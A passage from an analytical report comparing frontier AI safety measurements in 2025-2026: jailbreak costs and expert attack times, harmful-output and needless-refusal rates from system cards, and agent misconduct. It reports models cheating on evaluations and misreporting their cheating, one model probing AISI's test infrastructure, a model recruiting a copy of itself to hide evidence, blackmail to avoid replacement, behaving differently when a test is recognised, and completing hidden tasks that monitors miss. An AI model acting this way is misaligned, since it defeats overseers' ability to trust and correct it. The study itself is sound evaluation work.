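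A better way to compare two versions of a safety framework is to list every commitment in the first and record whether the second keeps, strengthens, weakens or removes it. The comparison should also record what happens when a model crosses a threshold and who can overrule the response. The institute's experts found no procedure linking xAI's danger thresholds to its release decisions, and noted that OpenAI's leadership can override the company's safety advisory group. Adding more thresholds would lengthen either framework without fixing these problems.

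## Attack tests: are newer models harder to jailbreak?

Outsiders can test a model's safeguards without relying on what its developer chooses to publish. Attack tests measure how often researchers manage to jailbreak a model, or how much work it takes. Tests since 2024 show large improvements in the best-defended models. Some developers' models have improved much less, and at least one new release did worse than the model before it.

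### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of research into more than 30 frontier systems. It reports that the institute's experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one leading model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another leading model released six months later. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as roughly a 40-fold improvement between model generations.

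The word "generations" suggests that both models came from one company, but the institute did not name them, so the comparison may not be like-for-like. The searches also differed, since an attack that was already public worked on the first model, while the second required a new one.

Each figure comes from a single search, so luck also affects the gap between them. Assuming the experts' chance of success stayed constant throughout each search, a gap this large would occur only about 5% of the time if the models were equally hard to break. Under the same assumption, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1 to 1,600. The result is fair evidence that the second model was harder to break, but it doesn't reliably show how much harder.

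The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. The answers it extracted were almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

Progress was also uneven across companies and topics. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's red-teaming, Davies said that jailbreaking typically took 30 minutes for one company's latest model and five hours for another's. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The institute saw even less progress with open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards using few resources.

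Later results suggest that strong defences have spread beyond biology. The institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks for AI agents. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

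### Does effort explain the difference?

In a public competition where people attacked a range of models, more capable models resisted only slightly better, although they might be expected to have a clearer understanding of what an attacker wants. The UK AI Security Institute found that models' scores on a difficult science benchmark explained only 9.7% of the variation in how well they resisted, a correlation of about 0.31, so capability cannot account for a 40-fold gap. The institute instead credits the effort and resources that companies put into building, testing and deploying defences, including extra safety training and separate systems that monitor conversations for harmful content.

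A weak correlation with capability does not prove that effort is the cause, and the institute gives no comparable statistic for effort. It bases its conclusion on what its staff saw while working with the companies. The institute also has some stake in the conclusion, since it helps developers find and fix flaws and depends on them for access.

The comparison between topics is better evidence. Davies and colleagues attacked the same model on biology and on other subjects, and the search for a jailbreak took about 30 times as long on biology. Differences in developer, release date or general ability can't explain the gap, because only one model was tested. Davies attributes it to companies' investment in protecting a small set of dangerous subjects. Some of the gap may instead exist because subjects with few legitimate uses are easier to block without annoying customers.

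This is stronger evidence that process drives outcome than the hospital studies provide. Those studies compared different hospitals, which differed in many unmeasured ways, whereas here the same model is compared with and without the defences. But the evidence concerns only one kind of process, building defences. Testing days, safety headcount and the length of a system card are only loosely related to that work.

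### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, measures a model's resistance to jailbreaks in dollars. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) tested the flagship models of four companies in June and July 2026. The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined into more than 100 million different attacks. They drew 1,000 of these attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

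The attacks had to get answers to harmful requests in five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each attack was first tested on eight requests per field. If it worked on at least half of them, it was tested on 24 new ones, and then on the full set of 72. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in one field.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-built attacks | Cost of finding one by random search |
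|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The expert's choices made a large difference. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with about 6% of random attacks. Biology was again the best-defended field, and random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models.

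The prices of $58 and $278 are averages, roughly what the team spent on attacking a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost to an attacker who needs only one. This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it unless at least four succeed, tests the survivors on about 100 requests and stops at the first that passes. The expected cost is approximately

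cost = price per query × queries per candidate × candidates tried

with an adjustment for candidates that are near-copies of one another. For example, suppose a query costs 5 cents, 5% of candidates survive the quick check and one in 50 proves universal. The attacker then pays about $32, compared with about $258 without the quick check.

By this method, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the field, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology. Attackers who skip the quick check would pay up to $954 for Grok and $6,200 for Gemini. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried, but the amounts changed a lot. The amounts also apply only to attackers who already have FAR.AI's software. They are therefore useful for comparing models but a poor guide to what a criminal would spend.

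The $14,200 figure is a lower limit that the researchers calculated using the rule of three, so it depends on how long FAR.AI searched. Ten times as many failed attacks would have raised the limit tenfold for the same two models. The limit is about 245 times the $58 figure, and the real ratio could be much larger.

A result of zero also applies only to the attacks tested. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to a model's replies, which can work better against strong defences but cost more to run. In a check against human labels on 600 responses, their automated judges wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes, so the counts in the table are probably too low.

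Another test produced a similar ranking. F5, which sells security products, ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last (F5 Labs, *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not*, 2026).

Differences like these are hard to see in ordinary use. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), most leading models almost never complied when researchers asked directly for harmful content, but one DeepSeek model complied 45% of the time under attack. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tested 39 systems with and without jailbreaks. None scored better with jailbreaks than without them, and none earned a security grade above "Good".

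### A minimum standard

FAR.AI also proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under version 1.0, no known or easily discovered form of the listed jailbreaks should reliably get a model to give usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI based this requirement on what developers can achieve with publicly described defences that several of them already use, so a model that fails lacks protection its developer could have copied from a competitor. A model that meets the standard may still be insecure.

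The standard measures a tested outcome but also gives evidence of developers' effort. Developers tested on the same date could all have used the same published techniques, so differences between their results are better evidence of effort than changes over time. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch statement, concludes that security is currently "a choice, not a limit of technology".

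A developer with weaker defences may now be working just as hard as the leaders but have started later. Timm and colleagues attribute the best defences to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. Anthropic deployed its classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content, in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced layered defences that July.

Testing time is a poor indicator of defensive work. OpenAI introduced the layered defences three months after the Financial Times reported that the company had cut its testing time.

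Broader scores for safety practices fit the test results better. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 grades ranked Anthropic first among these four companies, followed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, which is consistent with FAR.AI's results. A ranking of four companies would be this consistent by chance about one time in 12. The institute's grades also partly cover current harms, so the two measures overlap. The 2025 transparency index, which mostly covers other topics, placed Google above OpenAI.

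### Successive versions of the same models

The best way to detect a decline is to follow one developer's models over time. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 12 models from Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT families. The researchers, most of them at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and none at Meta or OpenAI, tried 11 known jailbreak methods on 60 harmful questions. They found that attacks generally succeeded less often against newer models, especially within the same family.

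Smaller models sometimes resisted jailbreaks better than larger ones because they often failed to follow the attacker's complicated instructions and gave useless answers. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect either limited ability or good safeguards.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found a less steady trend across Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1. The study was independent of Anthropic. Franco works at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, whose security lab built the attack software. An AI attacker used two methods on each of 7,826 harmful requests, making 15,652 attempts per model. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges, all from different companies, rated the reply harmful.

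| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that drew any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Success rate among those attempts | 6.3% | 4.9% | 10.7% |
| Success rate if one judge is enough | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| Success rate if all five must agree | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

The attack success rate halved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then tripled with Fable 5.1, ending higher than it was for Opus 4.8. Much of Fable 5's advantage came from not replying. Among attempts that drew a reply, the success rate was only 23% lower for Fable 5 than for Opus 4.8, compared with 53% lower across all attempts. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on how many judges must agree that an attack succeeded. The success rate is slightly higher for Opus 4.8 if one vote is enough, but three times as high for Fable 5.1 if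 the vote must be unanimous.

Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models and used a newer model as the attacker, which could account for part of the increase. But a stronger attacker should have raised success rates in every category, and on child safety one of the two methods succeeded about half as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. Franco could measure the attacker's effect by testing Fable 5 again with the newer attacker.

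Anthropic also kept most of its gains in some areas. On cybersecurity requests, the attack success rate fell from 9.24% for Opus 4.8 to 0.28% for Fable 5, then rose only to 1.17% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation, where the rate was 45.6%. The test cannot show why the model changed, but competition could produce a pattern like this, since customers dislike needless refusals and a company might train its next model to refuse less.

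Franco recorded 1,315 harmful replies from Opus 4.8 and 620 from Fable 5 across all the methods in the study, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either model. These results are compatible because FAR.AI counted only attacks that worked on three-quarters of requests about weapons or hacking, whereas Franco counted every success on a much wider range of topics and included attacks that adapt to the model's replies. A developer can block nearly all reusable attacks on the most dangerous subjects and still let through a few percent of other attacks.

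Evidence on other developers is mixed too. Ten of the expert-built attacks were universal against Grok 4.3 in biology, and none of those ten worked on Grok 4.5. But in the other four fields, the newer model was at least as easy to break as the older one. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, FAR.AI also repeated an earlier test of whether models will try to persuade people of extreme views, and found that GPT and Claude models had improved while Gemini had got worse.

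These results do not show a general decline. A race to the bottom should make most developers' models easier to jailbreak, but the clearest trends at Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024 are toward models that are harder to jailbreak, at least for weapons and cyberattacks.

### What a successful jailbreak is worth

An attack success rate counts every success equally, but a jailbreak is more useful to an attacker if the model is more capable. Some jailbreaks also make a model worse at its task, which used to provide a little extra protection.

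Jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, which limits how useful a jailbroken model is, but this protection appears to be weaker in more capable models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well five Claude models answered science questions with and without 28 different jailbreaks. The least capable model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while the most capable, Opus 4.6, lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length. The researchers work at Anthropic and tested only its models, but the finding goes against the company's interest because it weakens one reason to think its products are safe.

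A jailbroken Haiku 4.5 therefore keeps about 67% of its ability, and a jailbroken Opus 4.6 about 92%. If the two models were equally capable before the jailbreak, attacks on Opus 4.6 would have to succeed 28% less often than attacks on Haiku 4.5 to offset this difference. Opus 4.6 is much more capable, so the success rate would have to fall further, and a developer could halve the rate from one model to the next and still release a more dangerous model.

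### Why old and new results are hard to compare

Attackers improve along with defenders. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks for even the best-defended systems. If experts still need seven hours to break next year's best model, its defences will probably have improved, because the experts will have better tools.

Old attacks become easier for models to resist because companies block the exact wording of those that circulate widely. For this reason, Timm and colleagues adapted known jailbreaks instead of copying them. Published lists of harmful requests can also become easier tests, because they can end up in training data. Such exposure may explain part of the improvement reported in *JailMeter*, since the developers of the newest models had the most time to learn about its 11 methods.

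The choice of attacks can greatly change how much improvement researchers measure. Suppose last year's attacks succeed 40% of the time against last year's model and 5% of the time against this year's, while this year's attacks succeed 70% of the time against the old model and 30% against the new one. With the old attacks, the success rate falls by 88%. If researchers test each model with the attacks of its own year, the rate falls from 40% to 30%, or by 25%. The most useful comparison is to run the new attacks on both models, where the rate falls from 70% to 30%, or by 57%. This requires developers to keep old models available with their original safeguards, and they often don't.

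The choice of judge makes an even larger difference. Huang and colleagues compared eight existing ways of deciding whether a jailbreak has succeeded, using 330 replies that human reviewers had labelled. The judges' accuracy ranged from 29% to 81%. Only 73 of the 330 attacks had succeeded, so a judge could score 78% by labelling every attack a failure, as one of the eight did. The best judge was only three points more accurate than that. Another judge counted almost any cooperative-sounding reply as a success. Its published error rates imply that it would have reported a success rate of 92%, when the true rate was 22%.

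Two studies that use different judges may therefore score a model differently even if its replies were identical. A comparison over time needs one judge for all the models, as in Franco's study, and preferably the original replies, so that later researchers can score them again.

A success rate also doesn't show whether an attack works every time. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Microsoft, notes that some attacks with high success rates fail when repeated. It also found far fewer studies of defences than of attacks. Counting the hours experts need to find a jailbreak avoids some of these problems, because the jailbreak has to work reliably, but the number depends on who the experts are, and Davies calls it a "pretty rough metric".

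FAR.AI's standard will have the same problem once it changes. The group plans to revise the list of attacks as new ones appear, so a developer could pass version 1.0 and later fail version 2.0 even though its safeguards had improved. To show a decline, researchers would also have to test the newer model against the older version of the standard.

### The average model and the weakest one

If one model refuses a request, an attacker can try another. FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that safety therefore depends heavily on the weakest frontier model an attacker can access. An average across models can hide whether that model is getting harder to jailbreak.

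Suppose five frontier models each resist 80% of attacks. Four developers then improve their safeguards, while the fifth cuts its own to release sooner.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that models A to D each resist | 80% | 95% |
| Attacks that model E resists | 80% | 30% |
| Average of the five models | 80% | 82% |
| Weakest model | 80% | 30% |
| Chance that an attacker who tries each model once succeeds at least once | 67% | 76% |

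Average resistance has risen slightly, but a determined attacker is now more likely to succeed. (The last row assumes that the models fail independently. If they share weaknesses, trying several of them helps the attacker less.)

The average still matters for people who misuse whichever model they already have. If model E has only 5% of users, the share of their attempts that succeed falls from 20% to about 8%. The same change in safeguards would reduce casual misuse by more than half but make it easier for a terrorist group to get help. Tests should report both figures, with the average weighted by how many people use each model.

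A careless new company can lower the weakest score without any existing developer changing its behaviour, so a fall in that score does not prove a race to the bottom. Researchers also need to know whether a particular company's safeguards got worse. The weakest developers are still a sensible place to look for early signs of a race, because participants in the laboratory race experiment took more risks when they were behind, and because some safety frameworks let developers relax their rules if competitors do.

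So far, the weakest company has not stayed weakest for long. Grok 4.5 was last on F5's list in August 2026, but F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* later placed Grok 4.7 third. A vendor's ranking is limited evidence, but the change is consistent with FAR.AI's view that weaker developers can close the gap with existing defences.

The least protected model also counts only if it is capable enough to be dangerous. Open-weight models are nearly always the easiest to misuse, so the minimum level of protection across all models would be close to zero every year and show no trend. In late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Strong safeguards on closed models therefore mainly give governments and companies time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes available to everyone. If one closed developer releases an equally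 capable model that anyone can jailbreak for $58, most of that time is lost, however well its competitors protect theirs.

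## Behaviour tests: harmful-output rates and misconduct

Behaviour tests measure what a model does when no one is trying to jailbreak it, as is the case for most users. Some examine the text it writes when asked directly for something harmful, and others examine its conduct as an agent, when it runs code or operates a computer. In 2026 the leading models refused most plainly harmful requests, but many cheated on the tasks testers gave them.

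### How to compute a harmful-output rate

A harmful-output rate depends on a set of requests, a judge and a threshold. Anthropic's testers start with requests that plainly break the company's usage rules. In its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave the example of someone asking for ransomware that can spread through a company's network. By February 2026 Anthropic had a handwritten set of 6,000 prompts, which it ran in seven languages. A second AI model grades each reply against written rules for that subject. (Anthropic publishes the share of harmless replies, so a "harmless response rate" of 99% means a harmful-output rate of 1%.)

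The threshold for counting a reply as harmful strongly affects the measured rate because harmful replies are rare. Suppose a judge scores 1,000 replies from 0, for harmless, to 10, and gives 980 of them a 0, 15 a 3 and five an 8. The rate is 0.5% if scores above 5 count as harmful, but 2% if scores above 2 do. All replies above the threshold count equally, so a careless remark about drug doses adds as much to the rate as help with a bomb.

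A model's harmful-output rate and its rate of refusing harmless requests are only informative together, because a model that refused everything would have a harmful-output rate of zero. To measure the second rate, testers send harmless requests on sensitive subjects, such as how to store ammunition at home, and count how many the model refuses.

### Anthropic's rates from May 2025 to September 2026

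The table below gives both rates from seven of Anthropic's system cards. The figures in brackets are the same card's results for an older model on the same test. From May 2026, the rates are for models that developers access directly, without the system prompt (standing instructions) that Anthropic adds in its own app.

| Card | New model | Harmful-output rate | Needless refusals | Change in the test |
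|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Opus 4 | 1.57% (Sonnet 3.7: 1.04%) | 0.07% (0.45%) | – |
| Aug 2025 | Opus 4.1 | 1.24% (Opus 4: 2.73%) | – | English only, some new prompts |
| Nov 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 0.22% (Opus 4.1: 0.86%) | 0.23% (0.13%) | Six languages |
| Feb 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 0.36% (Opus 4.5: 0.31%) | 0.68% (0.83%) | Hindi and explosives added |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 2.02% (Opus 4.7: 2.57%) | 0.36% (0.31%) | Illegal drugs added, then a stricter judge |
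| June 2026 | Fable 5 | 3.06% (Opus 4.8: 2.54%) | 0.01% (0.35%) | New prompts on violence |
| Sept 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 5.33% (Opus 5: 3.66%) | 0% (0.09%) | Routine updates |

The measured harmful-output rate rose 24-fold between Opus 4.5 and Fable 5.1, but the test changed at every step, which alone could change a score substantially. Opus 4 scored 1.57%, then 2.73% three months later in Anthropic's card for Opus 4.1. Sonnet 4.5 went from 1.13% in the card for Opus 4.5 to 2.05% in the next card, after Anthropic added new prompts and another language.

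The test changed most in spring 2026. Anthropic first added illegal drugs as a subject, according to *Section 8*, an online summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card. In May it replaced the judge, which had given mostly very high or very low scores, with one that used the middle of the scale and caught moderate violations previously scored as harmless. A month later Anthropic rewrote its violence prompts to include fewer requests for rhetoric and more for help planning an attack. After that, the harmful-output rate for Opus 4.8 rose from 2.02% to 2.54%.

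The comparisons inside each card are fairer, because both models took the same test. Multiplying the ratios together gives a rough trend, much as statisticians link price indices when the basket of goods changes. (Mythos Preview supplies the missing link between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.) On this estimate, the rate fell by more than 80% from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.5, then rose about fivefold by Fable 5.1, to near its starting level. Errors multiply too, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the rate probably did rise in 2026. Fable 5.1 also did worse than Fable 5 in Franco's attack tests, which used different requests and judges.

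Anthropic attributes most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to illegal drugs, with smaller contributions from eating disorders and targeted violence. The model tended to refuse the explicit request and then add related practical detail. In one test, it refused to give a dose for an injection but described how to make injecting safer. Needle exchanges give similar advice, so part of the increase depends on how Anthropic distinguishes reducing harm from enabling it. The company says it grades strictly so that it can see more kinds of failure.

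People who use Anthropic's own app would not have noticed a decline in safety. With the app's system prompt, Fable 5.1 had a harmful-output rate of 0.47%, compared with 0.46% for Fable 5 and 1.46% for Opus 5. The decline mainly affects businesses that build on the model directly, some of which add their own safeguards.

### Fewer refusals, more harmful replies

In all six cards with both rates in the table, one rate improved while the other got worse, although some of the changes were within the margin of error. Anthropic may have been moving back and forth between two kinds of mistake, rather than getting better or worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Customers' dislike of needless refusals could push it toward refusing too little.

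However, this trade-off explains little of the latest increase. Fable 5.1 gave 167 more harmful replies than Opus 5 per 10,000 harmful requests, but made only nine fewer needless refusals per 10,000 harmless ones. Opus 5 already refused very few harmless requests, so there was little room to improve.

The needless-refusal rate may also miss refusals that matter to users. *Section 8* aside, Anthropic's cards put the rate for Fable 5 at about 0.01%, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions from Vals AI, a testing company. Fable 5 also refused about 35% of the tasks in a benchmark of long tasks for agents. Anthropic's figure and the outside results can both be right, because Anthropic's harmless requests cover 16 subjects, while the outside testers happened to ask about the two that Fable 5's filters restrict most.

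A related problem is that easy tests can reveal a sharp deterioration but not a difference between two good models. In February 2026 Anthropic tried to make its tests harder by generating 140,000 new prompts. It disguised the intent of the harmful ones and gave the harmless ones elaborate justifications. Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.5% of the harmless prompts, but Opus 4.6 refused only 0.04%. By May Anthropic had dropped the new set because recent models scored at or near the maximum on it.

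Models have more room for improvement in long conversations. In these tests, another AI model plays a user who pushes towards something harmful over many messages, and a judge decides whether the tested model behaved well throughout. In the September 2026 card, Fable 5.1 behaved well throughout 60% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 58% for Fable 5 and 69% for Opus 5. With the app's system prompt, Fable 5.1 reached 94%. The margin of error without the prompt was 14 points for both Fable models, so the two-point difference between them is not evidence of a decline or an improvement. Anthropic switched to a more persuasive model for the simulated user in May 2026, so earlier scores are not comparable.

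### Independent tests of harmful output

All these rates come from the company that makes the models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises how Anthropic presented the June results. It argues that the card discloses weaker handling of self-harm risks and of hidden malicious instructions, but gives them little prominence under a reassuring headline. It also finds comparable regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 and calls the pattern frontier-wide. Two companies are a small basis for that conclusion, though a race to the bottom should produce this kind of parallel decline.

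Independent benchmarks avoid the conflict of interest but are not yet a good substitute for a long time series. Stanford's HELM Safety runs several public benchmarks on models from many developers. Old and new models can be scored on the same questions, but developers can also train on those questions because they are public. AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark, keeps many of its prompts secret and grades each system against a reference system. Its "Good" grade covers systems that give between half and one and a half times as many harmful replies as the reference, so a system's rate could almost triple without changing its grade.

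An outside tester would need to publish the actual rates to show a trend of the size in Anthropic's cards. Anthropic could also repair the breaks in its own series by running each old test one last time, on the new model, before retiring the test.

### Agents that cheat

A model working as an agent can misbehave even if nobody asks it for anything harmful. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined this with cybersecurity tasks in which the model had to find a hidden string of characters, called a flag, by breaking into a simulated system. The rules limited what it could attack. AISI counted it as cheating when a model went outside those limits, or did something else the rules forbade, as a shortcut to the flag.

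*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models tried to cheat. Each model made 475 attempts, and the cheating rates were 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. An AI monitor read the full record of each attempt, including the model's reasoning and actions. Since the monitor can miss cases, AISI treats these rates as minimums.

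Independent tests under the same conditions show no clear trend across the three OpenAI models. With 475 attempts per model, chance could easily produce differences of one to three points. The gap between the two companies, about 13% against 8%, is harder to explain by chance, although attempts at the same task are not fully independent. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating, and suspects that the details of a developer's training methods matter more.

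Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems outside the task or probed the testing software for the answer. One model, given a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against weaker defences.

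Asking models whether they had cheated did not work well. They did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Reading their written reasoning was not enough either, because they often cheated without mentioning it there. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

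On METR's software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate of any public model METR had tested, but in AISI's test its rate was between those of its two predecessors. METR believes the wording of the instructions and the software around a model can affect how often it cheats. A cheating rate therefore describes a model on a particular set of tasks, and a rise in one organisation's tests is weak evidence of a general decline in safety until another organisation finds the same.

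In its system card for GPT-5.6, quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results." OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct.

### Why text and conduct can diverge

A model can resist producing harmful output and still misbehave. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated in both AISI's and METR's tests. Training probably explains the difference. Developers reduce harmful text by training a model to recognise dangerous requests and refuse them. An agent that cheats has usually received an acceptable request, such as fixing a program, so it has nothing to refuse.

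Training models as agents can also reward cheating directly. A developer often has a model attempt a task many times and uses an automatic check to decide which attempts succeeded. If a shortcut passes the check, training makes the shortcut more likely. Better checks would help, but they take work to build, and the model keeps getting better at finding gaps in them.

Longer tasks can make misconduct more common even if a model becomes more careful. Suppose a model breaks a rule in one action out of 1,000, and a typical task takes 20 actions. It will break a rule in about 2% of tasks. If the next model is half as likely to break a rule in each action but takes on tasks of 200 actions, it will break a rule in about 9.5% of them. This is an improvement per action but a decline per task, because a customer who hands over a whole task is more likely to get a bad result.

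Harmful-output rates can also rise while some kinds of misconduct become less common. Fable 5.1 gave more harmful replies than earlier models, but Anthropic found it less likely to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. On the company's broader audit of misaligned behaviour, Fable 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5.

Tests in which someone asks an agent to do harm fall between the two kinds of measurement. Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Haiku 5.5, from the company's smallest line of models, refused 82.6% of harmful computer tasks, up from 58.9% for Haiku 4.5, and 84.3% of harmful coding requests, up from 66.6%. But the larger Opus 5.5, tested without the extra protections in Anthropic's products, still carried out or attempted about a fifth of the harmful computer tasks.

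Competition has an uncertain effect on misconduct. Cheating often hurts customers, but they can punish it only if they notice it. AISI points out that cheating is most dangerous where success is hard to verify, as in safety research. A rushed release makes cheating harder to catch, because testers have to read records by hand to make sure that it has not inflated a score, and AISI warns that pressure to move quickly may leave them too little time to do so.

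### Safety scores that follow capability

A better safety score may show only that the model has become more capable. To examine this, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics in *Safetywashing*. They combined each model's scores into one capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of results that best captures the differences between models. They then correlated the capability scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks.

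Many of the correlations were high, including those of around 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgements. A developer could improve on such tests by training a larger model and present the gain as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Correlations were much lower for tests of social bias and for adaptive jailbreaks. For a test of knowledge useful in making weapons, the correlation was strongly negative, so more capable models looked more dangerous.

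A benchmark that correlates highly with general ability can still be useful, because a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer in that respect, whatever the reason. The most capable models also tend to come from companies with large safety teams, so some of the correlation could reflect safety work. Comparing models across the industry cannot separate the effect of safety work from that of general ability. Training two versions of one model with the same general ability but different amounts of safety work would be more informative.

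The useful figure for detecting a race to the bottom is a model's safety score relative to other models of similar capability. Suppose a ten-point gain in capability usually comes with a six-point gain on a safety benchmark, but a developer's new model gains ten points in capability and only four in safety. Its published safety score has risen, but it is two points lower than the model's capability would predict, which might be a sign that the developer did less safety work.

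This objection applies less to the 2026 results. Harmful-output rates for Anthropic's models rose as the models became more capable, and AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating. Ren and colleagues' warning applies most to improvements on tests that a more capable model would pass anyway, which are the improvements companies have most reason to advertise.

### When models recognise the test

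Scores can also improve because models detect that they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and conversation transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

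Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues put models in a fictional company where they could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. The researchers did not control what the model believed, so other differences between the runs could account for part of the gap. The gap is still large enough to cast doubt on any test that looks artificial.

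Measured misconduct could fall simply because models get better at recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks and unrecognised tests, but in only 1% of the tests it recognises. If it recognises half of all tests, testers will measure a rate of 5.5%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 90% of tests, they will measure 1.9%. The published rate will fall by almost two-thirds with no change in real-world conduct.

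In 2026, METR saw signs of such awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about its test environment to a substantial degree. Anthropic reported that its September model was among the most capable it had tested at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. In one test, Opus 5.5 succeeded at a hidden task 49% of the time when the monitor could not read its reasoning, compared with 6% for Haiku 5.5. These figures measure the models' ability to evade detection and don't show that they use it unprompted.

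METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. A falling misconduct rate would therefore be ambiguous without some knowledge of how the developer achieved it. METR regards it as a good sign that OpenAI did not train the model against its written reasoning, because such training would have encouraged the model to conceal its intentions.

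Monitoring real use avoids some of these problems, because the model is doing actual work. In its internal monitoring, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1, the sister configuration of Fable 5.1, working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs examined. This figure isn't comparable to AISI's rates of around 10%, which count whole attempts at tasks designed to be difficult. It also relies on monitors that a capable model might evade. But the company could track the same figure from one model to the next, and outsiders could check it if they had access to the records. METR says this kind of access is essential, because pre-release tests cannot show whether a model has merely become better at avoiding the monitors.

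## Incident records: misuse and harm in the world

Tests and monitoring show how a model behaves, but not how much harm people suffer as a result. Researchers rely on incident records for evidence of that harm, and these records list more cases every year. It is much less clear whether AI is becoming more dangerous to use, because the records rarely include figures on how much people use it.

### How a case enters the record

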